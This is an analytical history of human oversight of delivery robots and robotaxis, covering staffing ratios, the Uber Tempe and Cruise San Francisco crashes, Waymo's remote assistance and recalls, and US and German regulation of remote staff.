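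The delay is a serious problem for hot food. Sacra's *Queue Reliability Powers Ground Delivery*, based on an interview with two executives of the delivery company Coco Robotics, quotes the example of an operator with ten robots, one of which stalls. If the stall adds five minutes to the other orders, the service is "not usable". The queueing argument holds even though the executives were explaining their own company's strategy.

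### Where Seoul's 99.2 percent came from

Early delivery robots needed close to one operator each. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Oh?*, control centre staff were still accompanying robots from Woowa Brothers, the company behind the South Korean food delivery app Baemin, in 2021, after a year of deliveries in an apartment complex in Suwon. The San Francisco Chronicle reported in 2019 that workers in Colombia guided Kiwibot's campus robots in the United States by sending new waypoints every five to ten seconds, and that each worker could handle up to three robots.

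In December 2026, Rojas (2026) reported much higher figures in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*. The robot, in Seoul, drove 99.2 percent of its route by itself, and remote staff steered it through "every crosswalk, jam and stuck wheel". Staff reportedly watched twenty robots each, sometimes more.

Rojas cites the Korea Times for the percentage. The article, *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026), reports a 2 December announcement by Woowa Brothers about its Dilly robots, which deliver groceries from a shop in the Gangnam district. That announcement is the original source for both the 99.2 percent and the twenty robots per operator.

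The announcement isn't the source for the claim about crossings and jams. Lee's article mentions a crosswalk only in a photo caption. Two other reports of the same announcement, Lim (2026), *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own*, and 변 (2026), *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다*, don't describe staff steering robots across streets. Rojas seems to have combined the Seoul figure with general descriptions of how delivery robots work. Staff may well help at some crossings, but the announcement isn't evidence that they help at every one.

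The description of the staff is also out of date. Lee reports that operators used to watch every robot continuously, but that the system now gives them a specific task only when a robot needs help.

Lee's headline contains a different mistake. The 99.2 percent is a share of the distance, not of the journeys. If 99.2 percent of journeys needed no help, an operator would be involved in only one delivery in 125. Because the figure measures distance, operators could have helped with far more deliveries than that.

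### How many interventions fit into 0.8 percent

Assume that a delivery involves three kilometres of driving, 1.5 kilometres to the customer and the same distance back. Woowa Brothers has not published the average, but its robots deliver up to about 2.5 kilometres from the shop. Then people drive 0.8 percent of 3,000 metres, or 24 metres per delivery. The number of interventions depends on how far the operator drives each time:

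number of interventions = 24 metres / distance driven per intervention

The fleet drives about 7,000 kilometres a month on its own, which implies that people drive it about another 56 kilometres. If the robots run 14 hours a day for 30 days, people drive an average of 134 metres an hour across the whole fleet.

| Distance the operator drives each time | Interventions per delivery | Interventions per hour, whole fleet |
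|---|---|---|
| 3 m, to get around a parked scooter | 8 | 45 |
| 8 m, to pass some roadworks | 3 | 17 |
| 24 m, to cross a wide street | 1 | 6 |
| 72 m, to get through a crowded block | 1 in every 3 deliveries | 2 |

So 0.8 percent is compatible with eight interventions per delivery, or with one every three deliveries. Staffing suggests an upper limit. If a single operator covers the fleet and each contact takes a minute, 45 contacts an hour would keep that person busy three-quarters of the time. Many more contacts would be unmanageable, but several interventions per delivery are possible.

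The same figures suggest that staff do not steer the robots through every crossing. Two 12-metre crossings would use up the full 24 metres, and a three-kilometre trip through Gangnam probably includes more than two.

People could be involved at every crossing without driving the robot any distance, if operators only look at the traffic and give permission. A robot could ask for permission a dozen times on every trip and still score 100 percent, because it drives itself. None of the three reports on the announcement defines an intervention, so the percentage can't rule this out.

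The better evidence of progress is that remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their early 2025 level. Woowa Brothers has not given the actual numbers, which could have fallen from 24 to three, for example, or from eight to one.

### Staffing ratios in 2025 and 2026

Woowa Brothers has disclosed how its ratio changed:

| | Robots per operator |
|---|---|
| At launch, February 2025 | 2 or 3 |
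| April 2026 | More than 10 |
| December 2026 | More than 20 |

The fan-out formula gives a rough check. With two or three robots per operator, the neglect time was one to two times the interaction time. If robots now go eight times as long between interventions and each contact takes as long as before, the number of robots per operator should have risen to between 9 and 17. The reported figure is higher. The difference may be due to the change from constant watching to tasks on request, which lets an operator ignore robots that are doing well. Lee reports that the company credits the new monitoring system.

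According to 변, the fleet has 20 robots, so "more than 20 per operator" means that one person can cover all of them. That makes the figure a weaker test of fan-out than it looks, since nobody has yet shown that the same person could handle 40. With only one operator on duty, there is also no colleague to take the second call if two robots need help at once.

Each operator's seat also takes about two and a half full-time employees, because it is staffed 14 hours a day, seven days a week, or 98 hours a week. The ratio of robots to operators does not count the people who load the robots, repair them or collect those that break down. In *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다* (전, 2026), Kim Byung-oh, head of Woowa Brothers' robotics laboratory, says he expects the business to be profitable with 2,000 to 3,000 robots across the country. At 20 robots per operator, that would take 100 to 150 operators at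 any one time.

Preventing collisions is not the remote operators' job. 전 (2026) reports in *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상* that a newer, lighter Dilly model may travel at up to 15 kilometres an hour, while the older one was limited to 10. At the higher speed, it covers more than eight metres in two seconds, which is less time than an operator with 20 robots would need to open the right camera feed.

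#### Fewer interventions per kilometre or per hour

Serve Robotics, which Rojas says has more than 2,000 robots in the United States, reported in December 2026 that new navigation software had cut interventions by its supervisors by a third and raised the robots' speed in crowded places by more than half. Rojas does not say whether the reduction in interventions is per hour or per kilometre, and the effect on staffing depends on which it is. Suppose a robot travelling at four kilometres an hour used to need six interventions an hour, or 1.5 per kilometre. If the reduction is per kilometre, the robot now needs one intervention per kilometre, which at six kilometres an hour is still six an hour. The supervisor is as busy as before, although the robots deliver more. If the reduction is per hour, the supervisor can take on about 50% more robots.

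Statistics on remote assistance also omit help from people on the street. Rojas cites a study of online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a robot that was stuck. A CoBot would have asked them for help, and STRANDS would have recorded the push as a recovery. A delivery company that counts only what its remote staff do may record that the robot freed itself.

Help from bystanders will matter less if robots can deal with doors and lifts on their own. Dilly leaves its orders on the ground floor, and some customers hesitate to use it because they have to come down. Woowa Brothers plans to deliver to apartment doors in 2027. Kim says robots can already operate lifts and entrance doors electronically, without anyone pressing a button. He expects it to be harder to get construction companies to cooperate and to decide what residents should pay.

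### Remote operators in the home

A delivery robot's cameras show its operators a public street. A household robot that relies on remote staff shows them someone's kitchen or bedroom.

The Norwegian-American company 1X opened orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, at $20,000. For chores that NEO had not learned, an owner could book a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual reality headset saw through the robot's cameras and moved its arms. When Joanna Stern tried the robot for the Wall Street Journal, a person controlled everything it did. This is plain teleoperation with a fan-out of one, because the operator controls a single robot until the chore is done.

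1X promised that operators could connect only with the owner's approval, that owners could put rooms off limits, and that software could blur people in the picture. Booking a session lets the owner tidy up or leave the house first. A robot that calls for help whenever it gets stuck would give less warning, and it is most likely to get stuck when something unusual is happening at home. 1X also wanted to train NEO on the recordings so that it would need less help later, which means the first customers give up the most privacy and later customers benefit.

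Approval controls who can connect to a robot, but not what happens to the pictures afterwards. In 2022 the journalist Eileen Guo revealed that intimate photographs from test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum, including one of a woman on a toilet, had ended up in private online groups. iRobot, the manufacturer, had sent the pictures to a contractor for labelling, and workers in Venezuela had shared them. The people in the test homes had agreed to data collection. These workers were not operating robots, but a remote operator sees the same kind of picture live, along with the address unless the company hides it.

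## Robotaxis: from safety drivers to remote assistance, 2018–2026

A delivery robot that gets stuck can usually wait on the pavement until an operator answers. A robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself, may need a correction within a second or two, and stopping in the wrong place can be dangerous in itself. The companies that develop these cars have given people three different jobs:

| | Safety driver | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
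|---|---|---|---|
| Where the person sits | At the wheel | In an operations centre | In an operations centre |
| Who steers and brakes | Software, until the person takes over | Software throughout | The person |
| What starts the person's work | Noticing an error | A question from the car | A stuck car that advice cannot free |
| Time to respond | A second or two | Several seconds, sometimes minutes | A fraction of a second once the car is moving |
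| Typical failure | Looking away | Answering wrongly or too late | Steering by an outdated picture |

A safety driver who is watching the road can catch errors the software misses, but a remote assistant usually can't, because the car sends a request for help only when its software registers uncertainty.

### Uber's crash in Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The modified Volvo was on its second lap of a test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes.

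| Time before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | Also classifies her as an unknown object and a cyclist, and fails to predict her path | Looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Determines that a collision is imminent and leaves the response to the driver | Looking down |
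| About 1 second | | Looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | | Begins to steer left |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). It had slowed from 45 mph only because it was approaching a planned turn. The car travelled roughly 105 metres in the 5.6 seconds between the software detecting her and the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

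#### Braking that the design ruled out

Uber's software was not allowed to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash. If it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, it relied on the safety driver.

A rough calculation shows how much difference this may have made. It assumes that the car was doing 42 mph when the software recognised the danger, that its brakes would have taken 0.3 seconds to respond, and that it would then have slowed by 7 metres per second every second. The car would have hit the woman at about 25 mph instead of 39, with about 40 percent of the energy. She might still have died, but the risk to a pedestrian is much lower at that speed.

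The Volvo also came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* confirms that these were inactive at the time. Uber's installation switched them off whenever Uber's software was driving.

#### The last safeguard

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, intoxication and inexperience, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of drivers and its lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works.

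Uber had previously put two people in each test car, but it removed the second person after installing a tablet that made the monitoring simpler. By the night of the crash, it had also taken away an independent braking system, so one driver had to make up for the loss of both. Bainbridge had warned that people do this kind of monitoring badly. A camera recorded the driver, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. The driver deserves some of the blame, but so does Uber, which had designed a system in which one distracted person was enough to cause a death.

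After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and made Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### How a car asks for help

In 2020, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the public in the Phoenix area. Cars in such services still send questions to people working remotely. In February and March 2026, seven companies described how this works in letters to US Senator Edward Markey.

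Suppose a robotaxi reaches a hotel entrance where a van blocks the lane and somebody has put out traffic cones. Based mainly on the letters from Waymo and its competitor Motional, a request runs roughly like this:

1. The software recognises that it can't interpret the scene with confidence. The car slows down or stops.
2. It sends camera views and a question, often with a plan of its own, such as waiting for the van to leave.
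3. The company's system assigns the request to a free assistant who is certified for that type of question.
4. The assistant looks at the scene and approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around the van.
5. The software checks the suggestion against its latest sensor readings. If a cyclist is about to enter the path, the car waits or rejects the suggestion.
6. The car drives on, and the assistant becomes available to any other car.

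According to Waymo's letter, remote assistants answer a car's questions in "a matter of seconds" on average. The software keeps working on the problem while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it finds an answer before the assistant does. A car that waits for approval is at level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation, while one that proceeds once its software has solved the problem is closer to level 6.

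#### If nobody answers

All the companies that described what happens when a vehicle loses its connection have the vehicle bring itself to a safe state. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that an Aurora lorry would pull off the freeway, for example. If a Motional car loses its connection while getting help, it moves to a safe position or stays in one, and the company may send someone to the scene. A Waymo car looks for a place to pull over if it can't keep a stable connection.

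Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition. It resembles a spacecraft's safe mode, except that the car shares the road with other people. A stopped car may block an ambulance, and pulling over to the kerb can itself cause injury.

### Cruise's crash in San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath it. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as programmed, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

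These details come from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired, and the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

#### What remote staff could see

The car contacted Cruise's remote assistance centre immediately, but it dragged the woman for only a few seconds, too short a time for any assistant to understand the scene and stop the car. About three minutes later the car transmitted a 14-second video that showed the impact and ended before the drag. Staff who relied on this video would have concluded that the car had hit the woman and stopped. Cruise had the full 45-second recording by the next morning.

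A safety driver in the car could have heard the impact and looked underneath. Remote staff had only the pictures the software selected, and the software had misidentified what happened.

#### What regulators did not learn

On 3 October, before Cruise met regulators, more than 100 of its employees knew about the drag. In the meetings, Cruise's representatives played the video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the drag aloud. The company also left the drag out of its first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

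California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had meant to deceive them. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine in addition to $1.5 million to NHTSA. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

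Cruise changed its software so that a car would stay in place after a crash like this one. In its February 2026 letter, Waymo described a different general rule, under which its cars pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from a person. Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump on a fast road, but Waymo did not explain in the letter how a car first makes sure nobody is underneath it.

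### What the companies told Congress

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the companies where their remote staff worked, how long signals took to travel and how often people helped. His office published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

| Company | Location of remote staff | One-way signal delay | Can staff drive the car remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
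| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | No, apart from a 2 mph tool for clearing a lane |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

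Waymo is the only one of the seven with remote staff abroad. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. They learn local US road rules, but a specialist team in the United States handles collisions and other complex emergencies.

Markey's office treats the longer signal delay from abroad as a serious risk. The delay would matter a lot for remote driving, where research cited by his office suggests that 300 milliseconds can be dangerous. In remote assistance, an assistant needs seconds to look at the scene and answer, so the extra tenth of a second adds little to the wait. The longest wait for an answer would be more informative than the signal delay, but no company gave that figure.

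#### How often people help

All seven companies declined to disclose how often their cars get human help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests would be misleading because the software resolves most of them itself. That objection is reasonable, but Waymo could instead publish the number of requests that people answered.

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by 2026. The drop shows that the cars have got better at driving around obstacles, but because these figures are shares, the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

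Cruise had been more open, telling CNBC in November 2023 that its cars received help every four to five miles and that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

Waymo's staffing figures allow a rough upper limit. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, which drove more than four million miles a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or about 10.6 seconds of human time for every mile. The number of answered requests depends on how busy the assistants are and how long each answer takes:

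| Share of time assistants are busy | Time per answer | Distance between answered requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 seconds | About 1 mile |
| 50% | 20 seconds | About 4 miles |
| 10% | 20 seconds | About 19 miles |

Waymo's cars might therefore have needed people as often as Cruise's had, or far less often. The ratio of 43 cars per assistant doesn't show which is true either, because it counts cars that were parked or charging, and because Waymo's assistants answer requests from a shared pool instead of each watching a fixed group of cars.

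#### Shifts and mistakes

Remote assistants face a milder form of the safety driver's problem. They have to understand an unfamiliar scene within seconds, many times a shift, but they don't have to stare at an uneventful road. May Mobility gives them ten minutes' rest for every 75 minutes of work. Aurora's shifts last 12 hours, with breaks away from the desk. Waymo immediately decertifies an assistant who makes a mistake and requires more training before the assistant returns to live requests.

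In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that it followed an industry standard for remote assistance, including by keeping assistance separate from remote driving. This type of audit checks procedures and training, so it is weaker evidence of how often assistants answer correctly.

### Tesla's monitors and remote drivers

When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat of each car. These safety monitors could order the car to stop but had no steering wheel or pedals in front of them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla put its employees in the driver's seat. In January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides in Austin without a monitor.

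In its March 2026 letter to Markey, Tesla described the Austin service as "fully autonomous" since June 2025 and did not mention the monitors. As this history uses the term, the early service had a human in the loop inside every car, as well as remote staff.

Tesla gives its remote staff more control over its cars than the other six companies do. They can change a car's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards, and restart its systems. If nothing else works, they can steer it themselves. They may take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and the software limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla says that a car stuck in a bad place would otherwise have to wait for someone to arrive.

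At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres during a signal delay of 0.3 seconds and another 4.5 metres if the remote driver takes a second to react. That is manageable in an empty car park but risky beside a pavement full of people. Waymo's tool is limited to 2 mph, at which the two distances add up to about 1.2 metres. Staff can use it only to prompt a stopped car to creep from a fast lane onto the shoulder at fixed steering angles, and by February 2026 they had never used it outside training.

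Remote driving also lacks a protection that the other companies rely on, which is that their software checks every suggestion before acting on it. Tesla limits speed and acceleration and checks the connection, but a remote driver takes over because the software could not resolve the situation.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. His office contrasts this with an NTSB investigation of an incident in which a remote assistant gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

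The software can reject a path that runs into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. It has no such check on a person's answer when it needs help with something it can't interpret itself. If a remote assistant wrongly answers that a bus isn't showing its stop signal, the road ahead may look clear to the software and going ahead may look safe.

Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US licence or saw an outdated picture, but presents no evidence for either. Waymo had another problem with school buses besides wrong answers. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether a software update from late 2025 had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing the buses. Most of the violations happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

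### The San Francisco power failure, December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm this first. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars sat still at junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

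The company wrote a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. It now planned to give the cars information about regional power failures so they could proceed with fewer requests.

Ordinary fan-out estimates do not allow for a surge like this. Take an imaginary fleet of 800 cars, each reaching a dark signal after a minute of driving, with 70 assistants who need 15 seconds per answer:

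| | Every signal prompts a question | One signal in three prompts a question |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the assistants can answer per minute | 280 | 280 |
| Questions per minute if nobody had to wait | 640 | 246 |
| Average wait for an assistant | About 1.6 minutes | Less than a second |

In the first case, more than half of the fleet is stopped, waiting for an assistant. If the cars request help less often, nearly the whole queue disappears without new staff. But this also removes a human check when junctions are more dangerous than usual, so it is a good remedy only if the software handles dark signals reliably. The 7,000 crossings suggest that it mostly did, though Waymo did not report how many of them a human confirmed.

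Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, pointed out that his company's cars had kept running. They had human drivers, so they did not have to wait for remote help.

### Freeways and hand signals in 2026

#### Cars that did not know they needed help

Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 after cars had driven into closed construction zones. Some had passed ramp-closure signs, according to *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* (CBS News). The company issued a recall in June (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). It resumed freeway service later in the year, and the problem returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an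 injury.

Two incidents drew particular attention. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to overtake police on Interstate 280 in San Francisco during a traffic break. In a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, for instance so that workers can clear debris (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

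Remote assistance is poorly suited to such errors. A safety driver could have seen the cones and braked, but a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one detects no problem that would trigger a request for help. Even if it did request help, it would travel about 145 metres at 65 mph (105 km/h) in the five seconds an answer might take.

#### California's ban

The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction applies to both the commercial permit and the driverless testing permit (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). On 17 November, when the ban became public, Waymo announced that it had also temporarily restricted freeway trips in its other markets (Phoenix, Miami and Austin) (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*,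 2026).

Waymo's rides on ordinary streets continue. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it has in effect gone back to safety drivers there. The DMV has not set a date for lifting the ban, and first wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

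#### The November recalls

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. In a recall of this type, the cars need not go to a workshop because the company can update their software over the air.

The first recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had not finished a permanent remedy by the end of November, so for now it keeps the cars off freeways. The second concerns junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already completed the software update on 6 November.

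An officer directing traffic is also a human in the loop, although the officer doesn't work for Waymo and can communicate with the car only through hand signals. The software must retain an instruction when the person who gave it is out of view, and must determine whether that person has any authority. Hogan asks what a car should do if someone who is not a police officer waves it through a red light. RHINO's designers faced a version of this problem in 1997, when museum visitors tried to lure the robot towards the stairs.

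### Rules for remote staff

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistants' qualifications, location or response time. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes that companies decide for themselves how much delay is safe. On 31 March 2026, Senator Markey (2026) urged NHTSA to oversee remote operations. His office (2026) also announced a bill covering remote staff's location and qualifications, signal delay, and mandatory reporting.

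NHTSA does impose conditions in individual cases. Zoox, whose robotaxis needed a federal exemption, has explicit permission to use remote guidance but must meet training and reporting requirements.

California goes further. Its DMV requires companies to train remote staff, and Nuro reports that the department reviews Nuro's California-based assistants and adds them to the company's permits. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Within two minutes of an order from emergency officials, companies must also direct their cars to leave or avoid an area. This rule addresses the December power failure more directly than a licence requirement would, because it sets a deadline for the whole fleet.

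Since 2021, German law has given remote staff a formal role by requiring driverless cars to have a human "technical supervisor" who can switch them off and approve manoeuvres they propose. A separate regulation has allowed remote driving on public roads under a trial scheme since December 2025.

### Crash rates beside the failures of human help

Waymo told Markey that over their first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers in the same areas. By November 2026 the company reported 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury. Reductions this large are strong evidence that the service as a whole is safer than ordinary driving on the roads where it operates.

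There is much less evidence on deaths. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year over some 3.3 trillion miles, so average drivers would cause only about one or two deaths in 127 million miles. A company would need to drive several times that distance to show a clear difference.

The crash rates also describe the cars together with their remote staff, so they can't show whether the cars would do as well without help or how many crashes the assistants prevented. They leave out errors that don't end in a crash. The eleven incidents in closed freeway lanes did not affect Waymo's crash statistics, although construction workers may have been only metres away. Cars that stall during a power failure can delay an ambulance without appearing in any collision report.

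Averages can also hide rare, severe failures. Cruise reported in 2023 that, over its cars' first million driverless miles, they had been in 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers. That figure may have been correct, but it did not measure how a car would behave with a person trapped underneath.

Markey also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said it had none. Waymo and May Mobility withheld the information as confidential, Tesla did not address the question, and Aurora repeated that its assistants only give advice.
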